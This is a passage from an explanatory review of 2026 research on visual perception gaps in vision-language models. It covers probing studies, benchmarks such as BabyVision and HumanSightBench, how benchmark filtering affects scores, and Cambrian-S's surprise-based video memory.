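This is good evidence for readout failure, with some reservations. The classifier chose among only seven counts, while the language model could answer with any number. If the objects were about the same size, the classifier might also have inferred the count from the total amount of ink. Its success would then show that the tokens contain the answer, but not that they represent ten separate objects that a better language model could count one by one.

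### Crops that lose their place

Enlarging a crop makes small things bigger, but cropping also cuts them out of the scene. The model processes the crop as a new image with its own coordinates. Suppose a crop starts 600 pixels across and 400 down in the original image. A point at (610, 420) in the original is at (10, 20) in the crop, or (40, 80) after a fourfold enlargement. The model has to work out that (40, 80) in the enlarged crop and (610, 420) in the original are the same point.

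To measure the effect, the team showed the model a cropped detail from each of 50 *BabyVision* images and asked it to place the detail in the whole scene. Given only the crop, enlarged 1.5 to 4 times, the model was 40% to 58% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 72% at every scale when it also saw the full picture.

A question about a volleyball player shows how this leads to wrong answers. The model has to decide whether she is about to bump the ball from below or set it overhead. It answered correctly in all three runs when given the full photograph. When a tool returned only a crop of her arms and the ball, it was wrong all three times because the crop left out her low, forward-leaning posture. The team picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often crops mislead. The team's remedy is to return the full picture with every crop.

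### What the remedy gained without training

The table gives the average accuracy of the four models the team tested, by type of *BabyVision* question. "Crop tool" is VISTA, an existing tool that lets a model enlarge regions of an image but returns the crops without context.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Image only | Crop tool | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 163 | 42.3% | 53.4% | 78.1% |
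| Pattern recognition | 51 | 64.1% | 72.1% | 90.4% |
| Spatial perception | 91 | 39.7% | 49.9% | 68.1% |
| Visual tracking, such as following a line | 83 | 40.0% | 41.9% | 50.7% |

The gain on fine discrimination is very large for a change that affects only how the model receives the picture. Resizing alone, without tools, produced much of the improvement. Averaged over the four models, the overall *BabyVision* score was 44% with the original image, 53% with only the ordinary crop tool, 63% after resizing and 72% with the full method.

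Line tracking improved far less, by only about 11 points. Enlarging a crossing makes it easier to see, but a model must also keep track of which line it is on through every crossing, and one wrong turn makes the answer wrong. This may be why the gain was small, though the test did not examine the cause.

More tokens did not always help. When the team replaced its adaptive rule with a fixed token target for every image, Kimi-K3 averaged 78.7% on five benchmarks at 2,048 tokens and 73.6% at 5,120. If lost detail were the only problem, the larger target should have been at least as good. A language model that struggles to find things among many tokens could well do worse with more of them.

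Mistakes in covering or counting all the relevant objects remained the largest group of errors, at 30% of those left with the full method. The team had a language model, Kimi-K3, sort the wrong answers on those five benchmarks by cause. Kimi-K3 was also one of the models under test, so its sorting is only a rough guide.

Longer reasoning seems to help more in *ResVision* than it did in BlindTest. On BlindTest, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasoned before answering scored 71.59%, against 72.75% for the ordinary version. In *ResVision*, Kimi-K3 with the full method rose from 58% on *BabyVision* at low reasoning effort to 81% at the highest. However, the benchmarks differ, and Kimi-K3 could view new crops while it reasoned, but the Gemini model could not.

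### Grid2Matrix: the same split on coloured grids

*Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) provides a check on the encoding and readout results with other models. The researchers showed models a square grid of coloured cells and a key such as "white is 0, red is 1, blue is 2", and asked them to write out the grid as numbers. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so larger grids had smaller cells.

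The commercial models copied small grids perfectly but failed abruptly as the grids grew. GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of 12-by-12 grids entirely right, but none of the 20-by-20 ones. Gemini 3 Pro copied every 12-by-12 grid correctly, 47.3% of the 20-by-20 grids and none of the 32-by-32 ones, where it got 35% of the cells right. Guessing among three colours would get 33%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, got only 71.2% of the cells right at 6 by 6 and 35% at 12 by 12.

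Zhang and colleagues then froze Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and trained a small probe to predict each cell's colour from its output. The probe recovered nearly every cell at 32 by 32, where each cell is one patch of 16 by 16 pixels. Accuracy fell to 72.3% at 48 by 48 and 54.8% at 64 by 64. So the encoder loses detail only at densities far beyond those at which the language model fails. The probe used vectors from before the merging step, so some of the difference could come from merging rather than the language model. The probe was also slightly more powerful than a linear one.

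These results support the general finding of *ResVision* but not its threshold. Each cell in a 12-by-12 grid is about 43 pixels wide, and one of Qwen3-VL's visual tokens covers a width of 32 pixels, so there was only about half a cell per token. The model still did barely better than chance, so the number of objects per token cannot be the only thing that matters. Copying a grid also means writing a long list in the right order, and the open models' errors grew to the right and further down the grid, as if they had lost track of their position. The researchers told the models to give only the numbers, with no written reasoning, which may have made this worse.

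Increasing the number of colours in the grids from three to ten had opposite effects on the encoder and the full model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe's accuracy on 48-by-48 grids fell from 72% to 54%, while the full model's accuracy on 6-by-6 grids rose from 70% to 82% of cells. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours act as landmarks that help the model keep its place. The opposite effects are evidence that the two failures have different causes.

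A better encoder also did not guarantee better answers. One version of InternVL3.5, another open family, has a far larger encoder, and the probe recovered 100% of the cells from it on 48 by 48 grids. Yet the full model, with 38 billion parameters, got 39.6% of cells right on 12 by 12 grids, while the 14-billion version with the smaller encoder got 46.2%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the larger models copied grids better even though their encoder scored lower on the probe.

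### Recognising a thing and answering about it

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) is a less direct check, because its questions are about facts related to what a photograph shows, not fine visual detail. A typical question is which country a palace stands in. The researchers gave four open models almost 7,000 such questions and tested separately whether each model recognised the thing pictured. To pass the recognition test, a model had to say yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones.

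Depending on the model and dataset, the models failed to recognise the subject in 6% to 26% of cases. In another 13% to 21%, they recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. They knew the fact but did not connect it to what they had recognised. This is close to a readout failure, although the models failed to use stored knowledge rather than a visual detail. In the largest group (37% to 64%), they answered wrongly even when given the name, mostly because they seemed not to know the fact. These cases don't count as perception-rooted gaps, since better vision would not supply a missing fact.

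Passing the recognition test is easier than naming something unprompted. Vo and colleagues also warn that a model might pass even if its representation of the subject is too coarse to answer a detailed question. The split between perception failures and knowledge failures is therefore approximate.

### Which of the four explanations the results support

The readout explanation has the most direct support. In BlindTest, *ResVision* and *Grid2Matrix*, simple classifiers found answers in the encoder's vectors that the full model could not give. The evidence is strongest for artificial images of a few shapes or colours, and much of it comes from small open models.

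The lost-detail explanation holds for features smaller than about a patch. Zhang and colleagues' probes missed many cells at 64 by 64, and *ResVision*'s decoder could not rebuild fine stripes. The gains from resizing fit this explanation but don't prove it, because enlarging a picture gives small features more tokens and also spreads crowded objects over more tokens, which makes them easier for the language model to count.

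A lack of sensory experience cannot be the main cause of the errors that resizing repaired, because resizing involved no new data or training. Data may still help with readout. Zhang and colleagues found that InternVL3.5's smaller encoder kept much more detail after developers had trained it together with the language model. The probe's accuracy at 48 by 48 rose from 70.9% to 98.8%. They think that charts, tables and documents in the training data helped. If so, the encoder had lacked examples that required exact reading, which developers can produce in large numbers without a camera or a robot.

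These tests give little support to the action explanation. Resizing, which gave the models more detail without letting them choose where to look, raised the *BabyVision* average by 19 points, while a tool that let them choose their own crops raised it by 9. Line tracking is the exception, because the models scored only about 51% on it even with the full method.

None of these studies tested the readout explanation's main prediction, that training only the language model would close the gaps. A convincing test would have to use kinds of drawings the model had not trained on.

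## BabyVision to GPT-6 Astra: how visual test scores moved in 2026

Probes can locate a fault inside one model, but to find out whether the gap between models and people is shrinking, researchers need to give successive generations of models the same test. *BabyVision* is the closest thing to such a test for basic vision, and reported scores on it rose a great deal in the ten months after its release.

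### How BabyVision works and how people did on it

Chen and colleagues released BabyVision in January 2026. It has 388 questions, each with its own picture. Of the 22 question types, eight involve fine visual distinctions, five following a line or path, five three-dimensional structure, and four patterns. About a third of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer, such as a number.

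BabyVision took its task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. The team picked about 100 example pictures and found about 4,000 similar candidates on the web. Annotators discarded any picture that required reading or cultural knowledge. For each remaining picture, they wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of why the answer was right, and two experts then checked each item independently. No step removed questions because a model could already answer them.

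Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. They scored lower on some question types, including 80% on finding identical figures among similar ones and 77.8% on working out how a cube unfolds.

Children took a separate 20-question test. The team recruited 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12) from a single school population and gave each group one 45-minute class period. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored higher than the typical three-year-old and about 20 points, or four questions, lower than the typical six-year-old. The paper's abstract mentions the six-year-olds next to the model's score on the full test, but the two results come from different sets of questions.

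### The first scores

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times at its highest reasoning setting and averaged the results. The table gives the three best models and some of the question types.

| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Doubao-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 30.2% |
| Count stacked 3D blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 13.6% |
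| Find the same figure | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 26.5% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 2.6% |
| Lines observation | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| Logic patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 32.1% |
| Rotation patterns | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 22.2%.

The models did best where a rule describes the answer. A shape that turns a quarter circle at each step is easy to put into words, and a model that has found the rule can use it to work out the next picture. Counting the blocks in a pile also takes reasoning, since some are hidden behind others, but the model first has to identify the visible arrangement correctly.

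The scores on the two line-following types are harder to explain. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% on one and 13.2% on the other, where GPT-5.2 scored much higher. Either the two types require different skills or the samples are too small to tell. Each type has about 18 questions on average, so one question changes a score by five or six points.

### Whether larger models see better

Within the Qwen3-VL family, the score on *BabyVision* rose from 14.6% for the version with 4 billion parameters (a model's learned weights) to 22.2% for the version with 235 billion. This nearly sixtyfold increase in size closed about a tenth of the gap to the adult score. Scores did not rise steadily with size, as the 8-billion version scored only 13.1%. On line and path questions, the 32-billion version scored 8.8%, below the 4-billion version's 14.9%.

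Two other tests from 2026 allow the same comparison. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 multiple-choice questions in ten tasks, including reading clocks, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. GPT-5 scored 67.3, the best of 20 models, and did much better on tasks that draw on visual memory (82.0) than on tracking tasks (48.0). Three children are too few to say much about six-year-olds in general, but the choice of children alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap.

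*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) damages each of 100 photographs in 27 ways, such as blur, noise or a slight rotation, at five strengths. A model sees only the damaged picture and picks one of four combinations of damage and strength, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, reached 61.9%. Three annotators with at least a year's experience in imaging averaged 60.2% on a sample of 256 pictures, and their majority vote was right on 65.7%. Because people scored about as low as the best model, *DistortBench* does not measure a perception-rooted gap, but it is still useful for comparing models of different sizes.

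| Test | Model family | Score by size in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *BabyVision* | Qwen3-VL (reasoning versions) | 4: 14.6; 8: 13.1; 32: 17.4; 235: 22.2 |
| *KidVis* | Qwen3-VL | 4: 34.3; 8: 38.6; 30: 36.3 |
| *KidVis* | InternVL3.5 | 4: 31.7; 8: 30.3; 14: 34.1; 38: 33.8 |
| *KidVis* | LLaVA-NeXT | 8: 23.8; 72: 30.1; 110: 29.8 |
| *DistortBench* | Qwen3.5 | 4: 56.1; 9: 51.8; 27: 61.9; 35: 56.8 |
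| *DistortBench* | Gemma 3 | 4: 33.7; 12: 46.6; 27: 47.5 |
| *DistortBench* | InternVL3.5 | 8: 44.4; 14: 43.4; 38: 52.6 |

Wang and colleagues call their result a "Scaling Law Paradox", which is too strong, because the largest model did better than the smallest in all seven rows. But the gains are small and irregular, and on *BabyVision* and *KidVis* most of the gap between the models and people remains. Some of the irregularity also comes from how developers count parameters. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 uses only about 3 billion of them at a time, so it is large by total parameters but small by active ones.

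Wang and colleagues suggest that a bigger language model reasons too much about simple pictures and invents plausible details, but they did not test this. The evidence from models that reason at length before answering is mixed. Reasoning lowered the score in four of the five pairs of models that Goyal and colleagues compared, with the largest drop, from 52.4% to 44.0%, for Kimi-VL. It helped a little on *BabyVision*, where the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model that reasons scored 22.2% and the one that does not scored 19.5%. Writing down steps can help a model work out a pattern, but recognising a faint blur involves hardly any steps.

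These comparisons cover only open models, whose developers publish their sizes. Commercial models did far better on *KidVis*, where GPT-5 scored 67.3 and no open model reached 40. Size could be part of the reason, but nobody outside OpenAI can check, and *DistortBench* leaves GPT-5.4's size blank. Making a model larger is also different from giving it more sensory data, so the results are only indirect evidence against the missing-data explanation.

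### Reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness through training. They collected 1,400 more puzzles in the style of *BabyVision*, using a wider range of image sources and removing duplicates. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on these puzzles with reinforcement learning. The model made ten attempts at each puzzle, and another language model set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. Training took about three days on eight processors.

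Accuracy rose steadily on the training puzzles and on similar held-out puzzles. The score on *BabyVision* rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. The gain may have been modest partly because the training puzzles were easier, since the untrained model already solved 34.2% of them.

The gains were uneven. The score for completing a flat pattern nearly doubled, from 23.3% to 45.0%, and the score for completing a three-dimensional one rose from 22.2% to 37.0%. Questions about lines and paths did not improve, going from 10.8% to 9.6% overall, with mazes falling from 20% to 15% and line-connecting from 12.3% to 3.5%. These drops amount to a question or two each, so the training probably had no effect there.

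Chen and colleagues think this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason in words for longer and in better order, which helps little with following a curve. The reward may be another cause. It depends only on the final answer, and with three bins to choose from, a model that loses the line still picks the right one fairly often. The training then reinforces a lucky guess as much as a careful trace.

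The experiment nearly tests the readout explanation, but the training details do not mention freezing the vision encoder, so the gains could have come from the encoder or the rest of the model. The training puzzles were also of the same kinds as those in the test. Still, 1,400 puzzles and three days of computing can raise some scores by ten or twenty points, which matters for interpreting the later results.

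### From 49.7% to scores above 80%

By November 2026, developers were reporting *BabyVision* scores for their own models: about 82% for one that worked from the picture alone, and about 95% for one that could also write and run Python code. The second score is level with the adults' 94.1%. In the *ResVision* tests, four recent models working from the original pictures averaged only 44%.

Training on similar puzzles is one likely cause of the rise. *BabyVision* is public, and its pictures came from the web. Even a developer that excludes the 388 questions from training can collect more of the same kind, as Chen and colleagues did, or write a program that draws millions of mazes and piles of blocks and records the right answers. A model trained this way may have learned to trace lines, or it may have learned patterns specific to this style of puzzle, and the score would be the same either way.

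Code tools are another cause, and they certainly contributed to the 95% figure. With Python, a model can enlarge a region, separate colours, or mark every pixel that connects to a starting point. Once a maze's walls are in a grid of ones and zeros, a few lines of standard code can find the way through. The model still has to choose the method and check that it worked, but the program does the line-following that the network could not do. This makes no difference to someone who just wants the maze solved, but the lower score is the relevant one for judging whether the network itself uses what is in the picture.

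In an example from *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tools help GPT-6 Astra count objects by letting it mark each one with a point and then count the points. Across the tasks where tools helped, they added 4% to 20% to the cost. Longer reasoning could cost up to 13 times as much as the low reasoning setting, sometimes for a small improvement.

Better encoders and larger token budgets may also have contributed. Resizing helped in *ResVision* without any training, so a developer could expect some gain just from letting its model receive more visual tokens.

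Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from richer data, better access to pixels, or practice on the test's own format. They would need to know how many puzzles of this sort went into training, what changed in the encoder, and how many visual tokens each version of a model allows per picture, and commercial developers publish little of this. The rise does show that the scores of January 2026 were not a ceiling for this kind of system.

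### Where GPT-6 Astra matches people and specialist models

*BabyVision*'s 388 puzzles cover a small part of vision. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, dated 28 September 2026, groups 55 benchmarks, including *BabyVision*, into 34 capabilities and reports results only by capability. The study tested GPT-6 Astra and five other systems on the same inputs, using the strongest suitable reasoning setting for each, and compared their scores with those of people or of specialist models built for the task. The table shows some of Astra's results. The reference model is usually a specialist, but for finding an object in a 3D scene it is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an earlier general model.

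| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 | |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | |
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 95.8 | |
| Detecting objects | 89.1 | | 78.4 |
| Outlining objects (segmentation) | 81.3 | | 77.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 | |
| Fine discrimination | 86.1 | 96.5 | |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
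| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.63 | | 0.44 |
| 3D reconstruction (error, lower is better) | 1.40 | | 0.61 |
| Outlining objects through a video | 84.5 | | 91.0 |
| Restoring damaged images (decibels) | 17.7 | | 30.7 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

Astra matches people on reading text and on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, and it beats the specialists at detecting and outlining objects in single pictures. All six systems scored at least 93.8 on reading, but on outlining objects through a video the next-best system scored 57.9, more than 26 points behind Astra.

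Few of the weak results in the lower half of the table are perception-rooted gaps. Depth estimation means giving the distance from the camera to every point in the picture. People easily see that a chair stands in front of a table, but nobody can state the distance to each pixel, and here the systems are compared with software built to measure it. The same is true of three-dimensional reconstruction, where Astra's error was 2.3 times that of the specialist software. In pathology, the systems could often locate cell nuclei in a tissue image but could not tell the types apart, and a person without expert training would have the same trouble.

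Part of the shortfall may also come from how a general system delivers its answer. A specialist depth model outputs a full map directly. Astra has to describe surfaces and reference points, which the team's software turns into a map, or write code that produces one. A system could have a fair sense of the scene and still lose precision in that conversion. For restoration, Astra wrote instructions for a separate image model, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, instead of editing the pixels itself. In one dark photograph of a bowling alley, the pair turned four pins into five, added pins to an empty lane and changed the words on a banner. The result looked convincing, but the specialist's version stayed faithful to the scene.

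Ordinary people do clearly better in the remaining rows, which cover counting, fine discrimination and finding a described object in a 3D scene. In finding objects, Astra was 21 points behind people but far ahead of the earlier general model. In counting, it was 11 points behind people. Those two gaps are much smaller than the 44 points between people and the best model on *BabyVision* in January, although the tests differ. The human figures come from each benchmark's creators, who tested different groups of people under different conditions.

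### HumanSightBench and a counting score of 27.5%

Six weeks later, another study found much worse results for the same model. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group, contains 2,876 short-answer questions, from reading distorted lettering to judging which way a cartoon fox is looking. Each question had to be clear, have one correct answer, be answerable from the picture alone and be impossible to answer without it. Three adults also had to answer it correctly, each working independently and within 60 seconds. They could zoom in but not edit the image.

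The score counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at least once in three tries:

$$\text{pass@3} = \frac{100}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \max_{r=1,2,3} s_{i,r}$$

Here $S$ is the set of questions, and $s_{i,r}$ is 1 if try $r$ at question $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise. This rule is generous because a question counts as solved whether one, two or all three tries are correct. The average accuracy on a single try is therefore between a third of the pass@3 score and the full score.

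Even by this rule, GPT-6 Astra solved only 65.6% of the questions, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. The lowest of the eight models, GLM-4.6V, solved 24.0%. Astra's results varied widely by skill. It solved 84% of the line-tracing questions, though there were only 25, and 83.4% of the fine-discrimination questions. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions (36 of 131), and no other model did better. Its accuracy on a single try at counting was therefore between 9% and 27.5%.

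In one of the examples, the task is to count the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106, and Astra's three tries gave 56, 78 and 121. In another, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto", and four leading models all read it as "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on every try. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in *KidVis* that models shown a cat with five legs tended to say it had four. In such cases, the model's knowledge of how things normally look seems to override the picture. Su and colleagues point out that a handful of examples cannot show how common this is.

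The rings also raise doubt about how easy the counting questions are for people. To count 106 of them within the time limit, a person would have to count nearly two per second while checking the colour of each. Su and colleagues say they revised or removed questions that needed extensive manual counting. All three reviewers must have answered this one correctly, but it is still much harder than counting the eggs in a tray.

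### Why the two counting scores differ

Astra scores 82.7% on counting in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* and 27.5% in *HumanSightBench*. The main known reason for the gap is that, after the human checks, Su and colleagues ran models on the *HumanSightBench* questions and removed those the models already solved, to keep the benchmark difficult.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a model solves a share $a$ of some pool of questions, and that the screening removes a share $r$ of the pool, all of it questions that this model can solve. Its score on the rest is then

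$$a' = \frac{a - r}{1 - r}$$

With $a = 0.827$, the score falls to 0.275 when $r$ is about 0.76. So if the two pools had been alike, removing about three-quarters of the questions would explain the whole difference without any change in the model. The share would have to be somewhat higher, because the 27.5% score allowed three tries.

This is only an illustration, because the two pools of questions surely differed. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* took its questions from existing benchmarks, while Su and colleagues collected new pictures and wrote their own questions. We can't work out how much of the difference comes from screening, because Su and colleagues do not report which models did the screening, what score counted as solved or how many questions they removed. Both scores can be accurate, because the higher one estimates how often Astra counts correctly on a mixture of counting tasks,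 and the lower one estimates how often it succeeds on tasks that earlier screening showed to be difficult.

### What filtering against current models can and cannot show

A filtered test is good evidence that certain failures exist. Three people answered each retained question correctly within a minute, so a model that fails it has missed something that people can get from the same picture. Filtering also spares researchers who study failures from running thousands of questions that every model answers. The results can show which skills the failures have in common. In an earlier round of testing, before the team updated its results for Astra, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of eight models in three tries, compared with 16.0% of questions across all skills. The models came from developers with different data and architectures, so counting was evidently a shared weakness.

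Failing 72.5% of the filtered counting questions doesn't mean a model fails 72.5% of the counting that people ask of it, and Su and colleagues say that their scores do not estimate everyday error rates. The rankings are also unreliable. If Astra was one of the screening models, the questions it could solve were removed, which lowers its score relative to models that weren't used for screening. Nobody outside the team can tell which models were used.

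Filtered tests are weakest as evidence of a lasting gap, because filtering exaggerates both the gap at release and the progress afterwards. *BabyVision* had no such filter, so its scores allow a rough estimate of the effect. If Chen and colleagues had removed every question that Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved in January, about 195 of the 388 would have been left, and the model would have scored zero. A later model that scores 82% on the full test fails about 70 questions. If it solves everything that the earlier model did, those 70 are all among the 195, and it scores 64% on the filtered test. The same progress would have looked like a rise from zero to 64%, instead of from 50% to 82%.

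Luck adds to the effect. A model may answer a borderline question correctly half the time. If it fails during screening, the question stays in the test, and the model has an even chance of solving it on the next run. Scores on a filtered test will therefore rise somewhat even when no model has improved.

Choosing topics by looking at what models get wrong tilts a test towards whatever that year's models found difficult, though it distorts scores less than removing solved questions one by one. PerceptionBench, another test from 2026, bases its questions on the kinds of perceptual error that models made on earlier benchmarks, and people review the questions independently. Some of the narrower topics in *HumanSightBench* also started from observed failures.

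Researchers could avoid most of the problem by keeping the questions they remove and reporting scores on the full pool as well. If they then gave the same private pool to several generations of models, they could see which gaps persist, but they still wouldn't know the cause. Su and colleagues say of their own results that a low score identifies a gap, and that finding out whether more data would close it takes a training experiment.

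## Cambrian-S: more spatial training data against a new training objective

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, November 2025), from New York University and Stanford, tests whether more data can close a visual gap. The researchers trained a vision-language model on a large new set of questions about the layout of rooms, then added a new training objective, latent prediction, to address the failures that remained. LeCun, whose company also builds on latent prediction, is a co-author.

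### The spatial questions in VSI-590K

The training set, VSI-590K, contains 590,667 questions about 5,963 videos and 44,858 still images. The questions cover sizes, distances, directions, the number of objects in a room and the order in which objects come into view. For example, a question might ask which of two chairs is closer to the door.

People rarely write such facts under videos, so the team used software to produce them. About 354,000 questions come from recordings of real rooms in which each object's 3D position and size had already been labeled. A program used those labels to fill in question templates. Another 197,000 come from simulated rooms, where the simulator provides every position exactly. The last 40,000 use single frames from YouTube house tours and robot recordings, for which other models estimated the geometry.

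To compare the sources, the team fine-tuned the same model on each one and tested it on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about short videos of indoor scenes. The model scored 28.5% without spatial training and 56.3% after training on either of the two largest sets of real recordings. It scored 45.6% with the best simulated set, 32.5% with the best set that used estimated geometry, and 63.2% with all the sources together. The number of training questions does not explain this ranking, because the best simulated set had three times as many as a set of real recordings that reached 51.0%. Accurate labels and moving cameras may both matter, but the sources differ in both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

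Training only on spatial questions made the model worse at other things. Its score on EgoSchema, a test on egocentric video, fell from 77.0% to 55.2%. Mixing in general video questions prevented this loss but lowered the VSI-Bench score by about four points. The final model, Cambrian-S, used the mixture.

### The gain on VSI-Bench

The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, scored 67.5%, against 51.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Space-X* (2026) reports 53.1% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini reached 66.4% with an added system that collects evidence across frames.

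The table breaks down the scores by question type. The first column gives the score for always choosing the most common answer. Questions about counts, sizes and absolute distances require a numerical answer, and close estimates earn partial credit. The other types are multiple choice.

| Type of question | Most common answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cambrian-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
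| Count objects | 62.1 | 43.8 | 45.9 | 73.2 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 50.5 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 42.8 | 50.6 | 72.2 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 61.1 | 59.6 | 71.1 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 | 47.8 | 52.7 | 76.2 |
| Route planning | 28.4 | 45.9 | 53.1 | 41.8 |
| Order of appearance | 25.2 | 71.3 | 59.2 | 80.1 |
| Average | 34.0 | 51.5 | 53.1 | 67.5 |

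Both Gemini models count worse than a program that gives the same answer every time. A model can therefore gain a lot on this test by learning which answers are typical. This seems to have happened when training on one small set of real recordings, with 5,187 questions, raised the counting score from 18.1% to 63.8%, close to the score for always giving the most common answer. On a version of VSI-Bench that removes such shortcuts, Cambrian-S fell to 59.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 49.1%. Cambrian-S lost more but still led by nearly 11 points, so it learned more than which answers are typical.

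Route planning is the best test of transfer because VSI-590K has no questions of that type. Cambrian-S scored 41.8%, above the 28.3% expected from random guessing but below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three smaller versions scored between 25.8% and 29.9%, about the same as guessing.

The model's perception of fine visual detail hardly improved. The full training mixture raised its score from 52.7% to 54.7% on MMVP, a test built on image pairs that CLIP encoders confuse. Its score on 3DSR, which tests spatial reasoning about single images, fell from 54.5% to 54.0%. Training on more than half a million questions about rooms improved the model's understanding of rooms but did little for the kind of perception that BlindTest measures.

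### Long videos and the VSI-Super tests

Each VSI-Bench video is short and shows one scene. To test whether a model can keep track of what it has seen over hours, Yang and colleagues built VSI-Super, which has two parts.

For the recall test, annotators used an image editor to put a conspicuous object, such as a teddy bear, in four places in a video tour of a home, then joined this tour to others to make a video lasting between ten minutes and four hours. The model has to pick, from four options, the order in which the object appeared in those places. For the counting test, the team joined clips of different rooms into videos of up to two hours, and the model has to count all the objects of one kind, such as chairs.

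Cambrian-S scored 38.3% on recall in ten-minute videos, 35.0% at 30 minutes, 6.0% at an hour and zero on longer videos. Guessing would score 25%, so the lowest scores probably mean it stopped giving usable answers. On counting, it scored 0.6% at ten minutes and zero on anything longer. In one-hour videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall and 10.9% on counting. Gemini's counts stayed near the same small number however many objects the video contained. Two-hour videos exceeded its input limit of about a million tokens.

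Yang and colleagues conclude that no amount of data would be enough under the current approach. Their experiment is too narrow to support that, because it tested one dataset of mostly indoor scans. A stronger test of whether missing data explains the failure would train the same model to count objects through long recordings of many rooms.

### Predicting the next frame and measuring surprise

The proposed remedy starts with an extra output on the model. While one output predicts the next word, a small two-layer network predicts the features of the next video frame, meaning the vectors that the vision encoder will produce for it. The training adds the error of this prediction to the usual objective:

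$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\cos})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the error on the text answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual features, $\mathcal{L}_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to prediction. The encoder stays frozen. This part of the training used 290,000 video samples at one frame per second. The frames need no labels because each prediction is checked against the next frame.

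After training, the system keeps making these predictions as it watches. Its surprise at a new frame is the cosine distance between the predicted features $\hat{z}$ and the actual ones $z$:

$$s_{t+1} = 1 - \frac{\hat{z}_{t+1} \cdot z_{t+1}}{\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert\,\lVert z_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The value stays near zero during a slow pan along a wall and spikes when a teddy bear appears in a bathtub or the video cuts to a different room.

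For recall, the system uses surprise to decide what to remember. It compresses frames with low surprise to half their size before storing them in a long-term memory whose capacity stays fixed however long the video lasts. When the memory fills up, the system drops or merges the least surprising frames. To answer a question, it retrieves the stored frames whose features best match the question.

For counting, the system uses surprise to mark where one event ends and the next begins. It collects frames until surprise spikes, counts the objects in those frames, empties its buffer and starts again, then adds up the counts at the end. If a video shows rooms with four, two and five chairs, and the spikes fall at the doorways, the total is eleven.

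### What surprise changed, and a simpler way to the same score

With the memory, Cambrian-S kept its recall score at about 40% to 45% as the videos got longer. With surprise-based counting, it scored 38% when the team asked the question at ten points during a ten-minute video, and about 28% for two-hour videos. Two commercial systems for live video, Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime, scored under 15% at ten minutes and close to zero at two hours. Counting improved further when the team gave the system the true boundaries between rooms, so the predictor had missed some of them.

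One comparison isolates the new objective by replacing the prediction error with the difference between the features of neighbouring frames, which needs no trained predictor. The learned predictor did better on both tests at every video length. This is the paper's best evidence for the new objective, though it concerns finding the right moments in a video rather than seeing what is in them.

Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) responded within weeks with a much simpler system called NoSense, described in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*. It has no language or video model. It uses SigLIP2, an image encoder trained to match pictures with text, to score every frame against the name of the inserted object, and keeps the four best. It then scores those four frames against the names of the places and picks the answer option that fits best. The table gives recall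 scores by video length.

| System | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 38.3% | 35.0% | 6.0% |
| Cambrian-S with surprise memory | 45.0% | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| NoSense | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

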